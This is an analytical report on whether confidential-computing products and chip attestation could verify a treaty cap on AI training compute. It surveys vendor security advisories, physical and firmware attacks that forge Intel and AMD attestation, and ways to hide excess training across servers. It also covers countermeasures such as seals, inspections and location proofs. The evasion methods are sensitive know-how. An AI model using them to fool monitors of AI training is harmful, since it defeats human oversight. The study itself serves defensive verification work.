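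Both firms fixed the flaw, in different ways. Fortanix changed Salmiac, its affected product, to use a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. The virtual machine can then detect any change to the header. Edgeless Systems made Constellation, its older system for protecting whole Kubernetes clusters, check the header's settings against a list of safe values. Trail of Bits recommends the first method where possible, because the second works only if the programmer has thought of every dangerous setting. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* also lists fixed versions of Contrast.

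How quickly the two firms acted is less clear. Trail of Bits says it notified both on 18 October 2025 and knew of patches for Salmiac and Constellation by 30 October. But *GHSA-jxq2-hpw3-m5wf*, the advisory from dstack, another affected project, dates the discovery to 7 August. Contrast's version numbers support the earlier date, because its fix appeared in version 1.12.1 and an advisory dated 28 August already mentions version 1.12.2. Edgeless Systems therefore probably fixed Contrast by late August and waited for other suppliers before explaining why. Fortanix's fix could have taken less than two weeks or more than two months.

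Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would control the machine and most of the logs that might record the attack.

### Nine advisories for Contrast

Edgeless Systems publishes security advisories for Contrast. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for github.com/edgelesssys/contrast in go* lists nine from February 2025 to July 2026, five of them rated high severity.

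| Published | What an attacker could do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Impersonate the Coordinator, which checks workloads | High |
| May 2025 | Read workload secrets in the logs | High |
| Mid-2025 | Insert data into a container's storage | Low |
| August 2025 | Read workload secrets in the logs again | High |
| October 2025 | Make the virtual machine use an unencrypted disk | Moderate |
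| March 2026 | Run code inside the confidential virtual machine | High |
| April 2026 | Overwrite files inside the confidential virtual machine | High |
| July 2026 | Obtain login details for a software registry | Low |
| July 2026 | Crash part of the Coordinator with malformed input | Moderate |

The severity ratings are only a rough guide. The disk flaw is rated moderate for Contrast, but *CVE-2025-58356*, an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the same weakness in Constellation as high, at 8.3 out of 10.

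The February 2025 flaw resembles the relay attack, in which a valid report comes from the wrong machine. When a Coordinator recovers after a restart, someone has to supply the secret seed it uses to derive other secrets, and Contrast did not check that the seed was correct. An attacker could start a Coordinator with an acceptable manifest, supply its own seed, and redirect the customer's traffic there. That Coordinator would pass validation even though the attacker knew its secrets. Edgeless Systems fixed this in version 1.4.1. Until then, according to Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025), customers could protect themselves by keeping a copy of the original Coordinator's certificate and comparing it at each later check.

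The log leak is more embarrassing because it happened twice. By default, Contrast wrote each workload's secret to the Kubernetes logs, where people who run the cluster might read it. GitLab's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level* (2025) explains that Edgeless Systems fixed this in version 1.8.1 but did not carry the fix over to the main branch, so the leak returned in version 1.9.0. Version 1.12.2 fixed it again. Customers had to treat their secrets as compromised and set up Contrast again from scratch. In Corgea's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level*, the developers say they were defining a process to prevent such a return. Two states reviewing a new version would similarly need to test that every old fix was still present.

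The two serious flaws from 2026 would worry a Verifier most. In March, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the host could hide code in the tables that describe a machine's hardware, and that the guest's Linux kernel would run it. In April it disclosed that the host could overwrite security-critical files in the guest. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* notes that Contrast's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the host, so the product was supposed to stop both attacks. A Prover could have used the April flaw to replace the token counter after the training program had started, and on an AMD processor the launch measurement would have stayed the same.

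Nine advisories were published on eight dates in about 17 months, or roughly one date every two months. On average, one or two of these dates would fall within a 90-day training run, though some advisories would not affect the features it used. If the April flaw became public on day 40, the states could stop all 362 servers, review the corrected version, approve its new reference value and restart. A three-week review would mean three weeks of lost computing. Alternatively, they could finish the run on software that the Prover now knew how to subvert. Trail of Bits advises anyone checking attestation reports to reject versions from before a fix. This is sensible for a company, but it would let a software bug suspend a national AI project. The states would need to agree beforehand in the treaty who decides whether to stop a run, and how long the Prover may keep running the old version.

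The Verifier would also have to reconsider the first 40 days, and perhaps earlier runs, because a state's hackers might have found the flaw long before Edgeless Systems did. Commitments to the data and checkpoints would help, since the Verifier could ask for selected parts of the training to be rerun on corrected software.

### Why a short record proves little

Edgeless Systems develops Contrast in public, where customers, researchers and competitors can all look for mistakes, and it publishes even minor ones, so this list does not show that Contrast is the least safe of the firms' products. A researcher studying a closed product usually has to work from the compiled program or get the supplier's permission, and the supplier can fix a flaw without telling anyone. None of the eight systems in Trail of Bits' disclosure is from Anjuna or Opaque, but this does not show that their disk encryption,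 or anything else they sell, is sound. The security records of both firms are best treated as unknown, as are those of Fortanix's other products and of MarbleRun and EGo, Edgeless Systems' older tools for SGX enclaves.

A long record does not prove that a product is good either. Open review did not stop the log leak from returning, and within five weeks Edgeless Systems disclosed two ways to take control of a protected guest. Constellation is now in maintenance mode and new development happens in Contrast, according to Release Alert's *CVE-2025-58356*, so fewer people may be looking for flaws in the older product.

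Opening the code lets attackers read it too. A Prover could assign a large team to study the software, find a flaw and keep it secret. But a capable state could also reverse-engineer a compiled program or steal the source code from a startup, so closing the code would mostly keep out the people who publish what they find. Harack and colleagues propose large rewards for those people. The Oasis network, one of the projects affected by the disk flaw, set a modest precedent by paying Trail of Bits a bounty for its disclosure. A reward might attract independent researchers, but it is unlikely to persuade an intelligence service to disclose a flaw that would let its government evade a treaty.

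Buying from two suppliers may also protect less than it appears to. Suppose one state insists on Fortanix's software and the other on Edgeless Systems', so that a cheat would have to defeat both. The disk flaw affected both because both relied on LUKS2. CVELogic's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) connects Contrast's April flaw to an advisory from Kata Containers, an open-source project for running containers in virtual machines. Confidential Containers, which Fortanix now supports, is also based on Kata. A future flaw in Kata could therefore affect both firms, though this doesn't mean that Fortanix's new product had the April flaw. To make sure that two products were independent, states would have to compare their components.

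### What another state could read and rebuild

Two rival states can compile a program themselves and get the hash that the chips report only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file.

Reproducing a build exactly is difficult because a compiler may include the date or put files in a different order on each machine. Trail of Bits' *Confidential computing* describes reproducible builds for SGX enclaves as difficult, with no convenient and robust solution. Another approach is to compile the program inside a TEE, which signs a record of the source code it used. This takes less work, but both states would then have to trust the chip that signed the record.

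The four firms differ a good deal in what they let outsiders inspect:

| Firm | Open to inspection | Taken on trust unless the firm grants access |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeless Systems | Contrast's code, and the parts of Privatemode that its customers must trust | Parts of Privatemode that the firm considers outside the trusted set |
| Fortanix | Salmiac's code, and plugins for Confidential Containers when finished | Confidential Computing Manager and Data Security Manager |
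| Anjuna | Documentation | The Anjuna Runtime and the Policy Manager |
| Opaque | Specifications and tests for its open standards | The Confidential Runtime |

Privatemode comes closest to what two rival states would need. Its public code repository, Edgeless Systems' *Privatemode AI*, contains the source of every component in the trusted computing base, and the company says the build is reproducible. Both states would still have to check that the trusted computing base includes every component that could affect security. They would also have to rebuild Privatemode and Contrast from source themselves before relying on them.

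Privatemode's license is narrower than Edgeless Systems' advertising suggests. The company's *Confidential AI with NVIDIA* (2026) calls the product open source, with "no vendor lock-in", but the repository only permits people to inspect the code and build it for auditing and verification. An open-source license would normally also let them modify it and run it for their own purposes. A Verifier only needs to read and build the code, but if the company closed or a new owner lost interest, the two states might need a new agreement before they could legally repair it. A change of owner may soon make this a practical concern for Opaque's customers.

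Fortanix's plugins will be open, but they pass the important decisions to Confidential Computing Manager and Data Security Manager, which the company has not announced plans to open. A state that read all of the plugin code would still have to trust Fortanix about those two products. Similarly, anyone can use Opaque's open standards to write a compatible key broker, but the standards do not show how Opaque built its own runtime.

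Fortanix or Anjuna could let both states examine the code in a controlled room, as Microsoft and Huawei have done for governments. The inspectors would also need to compile the code there and take away a hash of the result. Otherwise they would have no proof that the company shipped the program they had read.

Running the software on a public cloud adds components that neither the startup nor its customer can inspect. The peer-reviewed paper *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2026) found that major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software and in some cases intervene in attestation. According to the paper, this contradicts the providers' claims, because customers of confidential computing are not supposed to have to trust the cloud provider. Two states would therefore do better to use their own servers.

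France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives similar advice in a position paper on confidential computing. It recommends dedicated hardware over shared infrastructure from a provider the user cannot trust, and says that users with highly sensitive data must consider the whole software and hardware supply chain. It also calls the technology very difficult to use securely. A state that could rebuild all of Edgeless Systems' code would still depend on firmware from the processor and GPU makers.

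### What the certificates test

Fortanix advertises three security certifications for its AI platform. They cover much less than this inspection does, though a procurement officer might take them as a substitute.

FIPS 140-2 is an American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. A laboratory tests one version of a module, and the result covers only that version. At Level 3, the module must identify each operator individually and resist physical intrusion, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the cover. Fortanix claims this level for Data Security Manager. Level 3 protection would be useful in a neutral data center, where each state might fear that the other's technicians would open the key server. But the test covers only the product that keeps the key. If Confidential Computing Manager approved the wrong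 program, Data Security Manager could work as certified and still release the key.

When the US standards agency NIST introduced FIPS 140-3, it planned to move the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list in September 2026. Fortanix was still citing 140-2 in October. A buyer should check whether the certificate is still active, which version of the product it covers, and whether Fortanix has one under the new standard.

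SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mainly cover how a company operates. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses controls for matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. A Type 2 report, which Fortanix claims to have, covers how those controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies a system for managing security risks, which includes policies, risk assessments, controls, internal audits and continuous improvement, according to *C5 Cloud Security Attestation*, a guide by the consultancy 27kay. In an ISO 27001 certificate for an unrelated company, Language I/O, A-LIGN (2026) warns that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified.

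An ISO auditor might well ask whether a supplier has a procedure for handling security advisories, and would be right to object if it had none. But the auditor would not normally catch a flaw like Contrast's log leak by comparing two branches of the source code and noticing that one lacked a fix. These certificates can help a Verifier judge whether a supplier is likely to lose a laptop or leave a former employee's account open, which matters for a company that would handle two states' secrets, but not whether the Prover can forge a training record.

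Edgeless Systems makes a claim more relevant to attestation. Privatemode's *Use AI without compromising data security or privacy* states that the service meets the criteria for "very strong attestation" in C5:2026, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI. It describes this as the highest grade the BSI defines for confidential computing in the cloud. The 2026 edition has 168 criteria, and confidential computing is one of its new subjects.

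KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026) summarizes what the catalogue requires. A provider must let customers verify the TEE's identity, its measured state and the code it runs. The levels of attestation range from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where customers do it themselves in an environment they fully trust. This makes the claim plausible, because Edgeless Systems publishes the trusted code and lets customers verify the service from source. It also means that the grade depends partly on the customer. A hospital that accepted the company's word for the reference values would not get the full benefit of a very strong check. (KolTEQ is a consultancy, and its summary is no substitute for the exact wording in the BSI's catalogue.)

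For now, the claim is best read as the company's own assessment, because there is no public sign that anyone independent has checked it. Edgeless Systems doesn't name an auditor for it or say that it has a C5:2026 report. The company says that Privatemode has passed a penetration test and an architecture review by two unnamed outside firms, and it offers the reports to Enterprise customers on request, but it does not say that either review used the C5:2026 criteria. The BSI published the new edition only in April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) reports that the edition will apply to all C5 audits starting on or after 1 June 2027.

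An audit would make it stronger but would not amount to approval by the German government. BSI's *C5 introduction*, written for an earlier edition, says that BSI neither selects the auditors nor checks their reports, and that it leaves customers to draw their own conclusions. A Verifier from another country would probably want to choose the auditor itself or send its own engineers.

The new criteria also conflict with disabling the products' updates under a treaty. According to KolTEQ, the criteria require regular updates to the trusted computing base. If a cloud provider disabled Contrast's updates for a 90-day training run at two states' request, and a serious flaw was announced on day 40, the provider could have trouble passing the audit.

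## Attacks by someone who holds the hardware

A Prover could attack the chips instead of the startups' software. Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four attacks on the Intel and AMD processors that the firms' products rely on. Three use a small device that costs at most about $1,000 and sits between a memory module and its slot. The fourth requires only control of the server's software and firmware.

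### What the chipmakers leave out

AMD designed SEV-SNP for customers like the hospital, which worries mostly about people with administrator access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the design is meant to protect against a cloud company that uses its hypervisor to attack a customer, but relies on the company not to attack the running machine physically. This suits the market, because a cloud company has thousands of customers to lose and little to gain from one hospital's records.

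A Prover has different incentives, because it could gain a forbidden model by cheating. It also owns the machines and may have a laboratory to attack them in.

AMD's security promise excludes attacks on the memory connections, tampering with the chip's voltage, and opening the chip's package. AMD doesn't rule out leaks through timing and shared caches, and it assumes its own factories and firmware are sound. Intel also excludes memory attacks, citing a paper it published in 2021. It adds that anyone relying on a platform should understand how it is physically protected.

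NVIDIA promises somewhat broader protection for its GPUs than Intel and AMD do for their processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who may tap the connection between processor and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, or unplug the GPU and move it elsewhere. The protection is supposed to withstand all of these attacks, but not one in which the attacker opens the GPU package and probes inside. But a GPU can't run in confidential mode without a confidential virtual machine on the processor, so NVIDIA's broader protection depends on the narrower protection from Intel or AMD.

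Asad and colleagues think the new attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. This is defensible for the cloud market, but for a treaty it means someone other than the chipmaker has to provide protection against physical attacks.

### Three cheap devices and a software attack

The three memory attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Someone who can observe or redirect the memory traffic can use this repetition to work out secrets. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided the problem, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server design was meant to support a terabyte.

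| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | EPYC Milan extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Hardware | Servers with DDR4 memory | Servers with DDR4 memory | Servers with newer DDR5 memory | Third-generation EPYC processors |
| Access | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to the memory slots | Access to the memory slots and control of the operating system | Control of the host's software and firmware |
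| Equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 | None |
| Result | Attacker reads and changes protected memory | Attacker reads secrets, including signing keys | Attacker forges Intel reports and steals keys from AMD virtual machines | Attacker forges AMD reports for any firmware version |
| Maker's response | Outside the promise | Outside the promise | Outside the promise, no fix planned | Bulletin on the first step, no action on the second |

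KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, is the source for the attack's price. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the devices for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks work only on DDR4 memory, so a buyer could avoid them by choosing newer servers, but TEE.fail works on newer servers too. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, using secondhand parts and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, which made it easier to dismiss the attack as one that only specialist laboratories could carry out.

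TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An intruder might struggle to gain this control, but a Prover already controls the operating systems on its own servers.

On Intel processors, the key used to authenticate SGX and TDX reports passes through ordinary memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine that Intel's service still rated as fully up to date. AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate secure processor. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the team stole a signing key from software running in a confidential virtual machine, but did not obtain the chip's own attestation key.

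*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software attack that reached the root of trust in AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, derived from a root secret in the chip, so that an attacker who breaks into old firmware learns only an old key. This attack obtained the root secret itself, which yields the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Researchers had done this in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage. A camera pointed at the server would record nothing unusual during the software attack, except perhaps some restarts.

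AMD published a bulletin in May 2026 on the flaw that gives the attacker a way in. In April it had replied that the root-secret flaw needed no action, because an attacker would first have to exploit a weakness it had disclosed earlier. But no update can remove that earlier weakness from Milan servers, because it involves boot code fixed in the silicon. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks this way in. They did not demonstrate the rest of the attack on those chips, so the known damage is limited to Milan.

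### A stolen key and a false total

A spy who copies the signing key of a server's chip can falsely report that the server is running any approved program, for as long as anyone accepts the key. Fortanix, Edgeless Systems, Anjuna and Opaque all base their checks on the chip's signature, so switching between them would not prevent this attack.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on services whose operators can gain by cheating. In BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, protects its data with one master key shared by all the machines that validate transactions, and an attack on one machine was enough to obtain that key.

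A training cluster should therefore avoid secrets that every server depends on. Edgeless Systems' Coordinator is a weak point because it signs the certificates that let workloads join the cluster. A Prover who read its signing key from memory could admit hidden servers without forging any chip reports. The theft of a software key on Zen 5 suggests that AMD processors would not protect the signing key.

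In the capped training run, the damage from a stolen key depends on which servers sign the token count. Suppose the Prover performs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% over the cap, on its 362 servers. If one server adds up the tokens and signs the total, the Prover can report a false total by stealing that server's key alone.

Now suppose each server signs its own count and the Verifier adds them up. Each server really performs about 3.315 × 10²² operations. To bring the reported total down to 10²⁵, the Prover has to hide 2 × 10²⁴:

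2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.315 × 10²²) ≈ 60.3

So at least 61 servers would have to report no work, which would look suspicious. If each dishonest server instead reported half its work, the Prover would need 121 stolen keys.

Ansari argues that even a state could not attack thousands of chips one by one. This is persuasive for laboratory work such as editing circuits, but less so for attacks that use a memory device. Schneier says the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. At that rate, attacking 121 servers would take about six hours, plus the time to prepare the device and open each machine. Separate signatures make cheating more laborious and more visible, but a state could still do it.

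### Passing the GPU check without breaking the GPU

None of the four attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but Chuang and colleagues still passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own.

The trick works because the Verifier relies on measured software in the confidential virtual machine to identify the attached GPU. Gu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the design. The virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. If Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager received a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report, it could issue a certificate for two chips that had never been in the same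 machine.

The GPU itself looks like a harder target. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip during manufacture, and only one internal security processor can read it. Code and data are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it runs, but this memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues say probing it would be difficult and would probably destroy the silicon. A state could afford to ruin many GPUs while it practiced, though. Ansari cites a RAND report that says the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

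Outsiders also find it hard to judge how strong the GPU's protection is, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, a conference talk and intercepted messages between components. The talk and the patents differed on which internal processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But two rival states would be unlikely to approve a design if they could not establish which part signs the attestation reports. The study also covered only a single H100 at a time, so it offers little evidence about the encrypted links between GPUs in Blackwell servers.

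### What the firms' software could still do

A supplier could set a policy that excludes the weakest hardware. Excluding Milan would be little burden in a new cluster. The policy would have to exclude the whole generation, because a thief who can sign as any firmware version could get around a rule requiring recent firmware. Excluding servers with DDR4 would prevent the known forms of Battering RAM and WireTap. Excluding everything that TEE.fail affects would leave hardly any current Intel or AMD servers.

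The policy could also require newer defenses. AMD's current firmware checks at startup for one kind of memory manipulation and records in the attestation report that it has completed the check. Against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses, Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. These measures help against an attacker who alters what the processor reads from memory, but not against TEE.fail, which only observes the traffic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

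A stolen key can't be revoked until someone learns of the theft. A criminal might reveal the theft by selling the key, but a state would keep quiet. Once the theft is discovered, the victim normally still has to report it to the chipmaker and wait for the chipmaker to act.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a faster method. The organization that runs the servers signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier. A Verifier checks the chip's report as usual, then checks that the identifier belongs to a certified machine. The organization can withdraw a certificate itself at any time. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors. The prototype also works with AMD's reports and, in emulation, with Arm's. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast already accepts a list of permitted chips.

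Such a list protects against keys stolen from unlisted servers, but not against keys stolen from listed ones. The chipmaker's certificate ties each key to a particular chip, so a key from an unlisted server won't match the list, even if the attacker can forge reports with it. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organization's own machines, which doesn't hold in the Prover's data center because the organization itself is the attacker.

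Requiring more evidence helps only if the attacker can't falsify all of it in the same way. A second product that checks the same Intel signature adds nothing, and a GPU report adds little once the processor's report is false. Network devices, power meters and reruns of the training are more useful because they do not depend on the processor's key. Suppose the Prover divides its training record into 100 stretches and hides the extra training in one of them. Rerunning ten stretches chosen at random would have a one in ten chance of catching it. The Verifier would do better to begin with stretches where the weights changed more than usual.

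### Seals that show when someone opened a server

The software can't detect whether anyone has touched the machine, so the Verifier needs another way to check. Ansari's standard of tamper evidence suits the memory attacks quite well, because an attacker has to open the server and install a device. A numbered seal on the case and a camera above the rack could reveal this, and the states wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

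Ansari also describes a more ambitious design by Petrie and colleagues, in which a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If someone broke in, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security could take several years, and that early versions may have to compromise on it. States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to use seals, cameras and guards.

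If inspectors visit every 30 days and find a broken seal on a server, they can no longer trust the reports that the Verifier has accepted from it since the last visit. In the declared run, one server performs about 8.3 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, less than a thousandth of the cap, so the two states could tolerate one unexplained broken seal, but not 100. A broken seal on the Coordinator's server would put the whole month's record in doubt.

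Inspectors have less time to respond to a stolen signing key than to diverted nuclear material. A state still has to turn the material into a weapon, but a thief can use the key immediately, and can remove the device and close the case. The seal therefore has to survive until someone checks it, which must happen before the states rely on the result.

The Prover might also have stolen the keys before the first inspector arrived. Sakurai notes that an organization can reset a server's platform data when it installs the machine, using tools such as Intel's factory reset for SGX. Inspectors could watch the reset and seal the case immediately afterwards. But Milan's root secret is fixed in the chip's fuses, so the states would have to replace those processors. They would also have to control firmware changes on every server, because a seal on the case doesn't stop an attack through software.

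Repairs would complicate this. After each of the example cluster's 30 or so failures, an inspector might have to watch a technician open the case and then apply a new seal. Otherwise the Prover could use a broken fan as an excuse to install a memory device.

### Proving which building a server is in

Standard attestation identifies the software a machine is running but not where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centers. Software compares the TPM's record with the processor's report, and a mismatch would expose an operator who had combined evidence from two machines. If the TPM evidence fails, the Verifier has only standard attestation.

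The method assumes that the cloud company will not tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose more in reputation and future business from an attack than it could gain. Their threat model excludes physical tampering with the processors and TPMs, and attacks on the machines before they reach the data center.

The prototype ran on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. The method needs measurements taken after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP lacks. Contrast's confidential GPU servers use AMD processors, so the method would not work on them in this form.

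A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members may have to inspect a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio beacon to it before adding it, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers this costly compared with letting each organization certify its own machines. The process may still be worthwhile for two rival states, because a majority in a two-member registry means both members, so neither state could add a machine alone.

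### In the Prover's own data center

Proof of Cloud gives the weakest assurance when the Prover runs the data center. Rezabek and colleagues treat the operator as a disinterested third party, but here the operator would be the Prover itself or a company it controls. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might accept the damage to its reputation from tampering. If the Verifier helped to certify the TPMs, the method could still show that a report came from a declared site, which would make it harder to relay reports from elsewhere. It could not show whether the Prover had tampered with the servers at that site.

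Mutual inspection restores more of attestation's value. If inspectors watched the reset, sealed every case, controlled the firmware and had no gaps in their record, the Verifier could rely on attestation for roughly the protection it gives a cloud customer against the people who operate the software. This would require people to be present at 362 servers for three months, a much larger undertaking than installing Fortanix's or Edgeless Systems' products.

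Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who did not yet consider the top level technically or organizationally feasible. That level includes short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive tests of sample hardware. Until that level is feasible, attestation reports from the Prover's site are best treated as one piece of evidence to compare with network records and reruns. An honest Prover's reports would still make those comparisons easier.

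On the published evidence, current AMD processors are a better choice here than Intel's, because TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key. The advantage is modest, since a Prover could still steal the keys the training software uses, and researchers might find another way to get the root secret.

### In a neutral data center

The assumption behind Proof of Cloud is more realistic in a building that both states guard. Each state could separately certify the TPMs and chip identifiers, and the software could refuse any machine without both certificates. Technicians would work only with a guard from each state present, even on short visits, because TEE.fail may take only minutes once the attacker's device is ready.

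The main danger here is theft of secrets rather than a forged record. AMD's attestation key is better protected than Intel's, but that does little to prevent theft, because memory attacks can expose secrets inside confidential virtual machines on both companies' processors. So guards and sealed cases matter as much for AMD servers as for Intel ones.

Because there are few machines, the states could also afford to buy more servers than they needed and choose at random which ones to install, which would make it harder to plant a few altered machines. Random selection would not help if a chipmaker or factory had put the same backdoor in every chip, which Ansari considers a more serious danger than attacks on single chips.

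## Customers, owners and rival suppliers

Two states choosing a supplier would examine the company as well as its code. Over a treaty that might last ten years, a change of owner or a refused export license could do as much damage as a flaw in the disk encryption. The four firms publish only part of what the states would need to know, mostly in press releases that don't clearly separate paying customers from business partners.

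| Firm | Headquarters | Users, and what they run | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortanix | Santa Clara, California | Unnamed banks, government agencies and defense units | HPE, NVIDIA, L&T Vyoma, Rafay Systems, Spectro Cloud |
| Anjuna | Palo Alto, California | US Navy, in a test of language models | NVIDIA |
| Edgeless Systems | Bochum, Germany | Germany's electronic health record; Capgemini's coding assistants | NVIDIA |
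| Opaque | San Francisco, California | ServiceNow, Encore Capital, Accenture and Anthropic, listed as "customers and partners" | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi |

### Users, testers and partners

Edgeless Systems has the best public evidence of work on a national system. Edgeless Systems (2026) says its technology is embedded in the ePA, Germany's electronic health record, and protects the data of 50 million patients. The word "embedded" suggests that the firm supplies one component and others run the service. Its AI business is newer. The consultancy Capgemini uses Privatemode for coding assistants, a supplier of hospital software uses it for transcription, and governments have piloted it with AI agents.

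Fortanix names partners but not customers. Fortanix (2025) says "leading enterprises and government agencies" trust it. CybersecTools' *Fortanix Confidential Computing*, a product directory entry, adds financial institutions, federal agencies and defense units. Salivio (2026), in *Fortanix adds confidential containers support for AI*, says Fortanix is targeting finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and government. Its newest partnership, described in Rafay Systems' *Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises Deliver Confidential* (2026), is a joint product for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing), clouds that serve a single country's AI needs, and large businesses. Such deals show that other companies find Fortanix's software worth combining with their own, but not how many customers have bought the joint products.

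Anjuna's best-documented user is the US Navy, which only ran a test. According to Anjuna (2024), the Navy ran Meta's Llama 3 models on protected H100 GPUs and set up the environments in less than an hour. The company doesn't mention a later purchase. It also says that its bookings and customer base more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give either total.

Opaque's relationship with Anthropic before the sale is unclear. In February, Opaque (2026) listed Anthropic among its "customers and partners", and Crowdfund Insider's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B to Expand Confidential AI Platform for Enterprises* used the same phrase. A company release that City AM carried in May included Anthropic in Opaque's "customer base". None of them says what Anthropic ran or whether it paid. The February release also says that Anthropic has "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI, which could refer to the technique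 in general. Anthropic now owns Opaque, so a Verifier shouldn't count Anthropic as an independent customer vouching for the product.

### What the experience is worth

A company that sells to banks and health systems has to answer auditors, keep old versions working, and repair faults at night. Verifying a treaty would require the same skills, and a research group with better cryptography might never have done any of this work.

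But these customers want the protection to work. If a bank's server fails attestation, the bank can send the supplier its logs, perhaps give an engineer remote access, and have the server running again by the next morning. If the same thing happened in the capped training run, the Verifier would want to know whether the Prover had caused the failure, and the Prover would not want a foreign engineer reading its logs. Both states would need copies of every message to the support desk, and the supplier would need staff whom both states would allow into the building. None of the firms' announcements describes support on these terms.

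Inspectors from a rival state would also go further than an auditor, who checks a company's procedures with its cooperation. The inspectors would have to assume that the supplier might be working for the other side. They could ask to interview its programmers, or to trace an update from one programmer's laptop to the finished release. Edgeless Systems is best prepared for questions about code, because it publishes so much of it. The health record and the Navy test provide little evidence of how a firm would cope with the inspectors' other demands.

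### Investors and governments

Inspectors would look closely at Opaque's investors. The company raised $24 million in February at a valuation of about $300 million. Walden Catalyst led the round, and Intel's venture arm, Intel Capital, invested again. The new investor was the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. SiliconANGLE lists earlier rounds of $9.5 million in 2021 and $22 million in 2022, bringing the total to $55.5 million.

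Three months after ATRC invested, Opaque bought its confidential-training technology from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), ATRC's research arm. ATRC therefore had an interest in both the buyer and the seller. According to Opaque (2026), Faisal Al Bannai, who heads ATRC and advises the UAE's president, oversaw the deal together with Opaque's co-founder Ion Stoica. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the purchase gave Opaque an entry into government-backed AI programs.

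Anjuna has raised $67 million in the four rounds that Insight Partners describes: $3 million in 2018, $9 million in 2020, $30 million in 2021 and $25 million in August 2024. Insight Partners led the 2021 round. The leaders of the 2024 round were AI Capital Partners, M Ventures (the venture fund of the German company Merck KGaA) and SineWave Ventures, which helps technology companies sell to the American public sector and large businesses. M Ventures and SineWave each gained a seat on Anjuna's board.

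Fortanix named no investors in its 2025 release, and Edgeless Systems named none in its 2026 release. A Verifier should ask both firms for a full list of shareholders, because a single investor with links to an intelligence service could disqualify a supplier.

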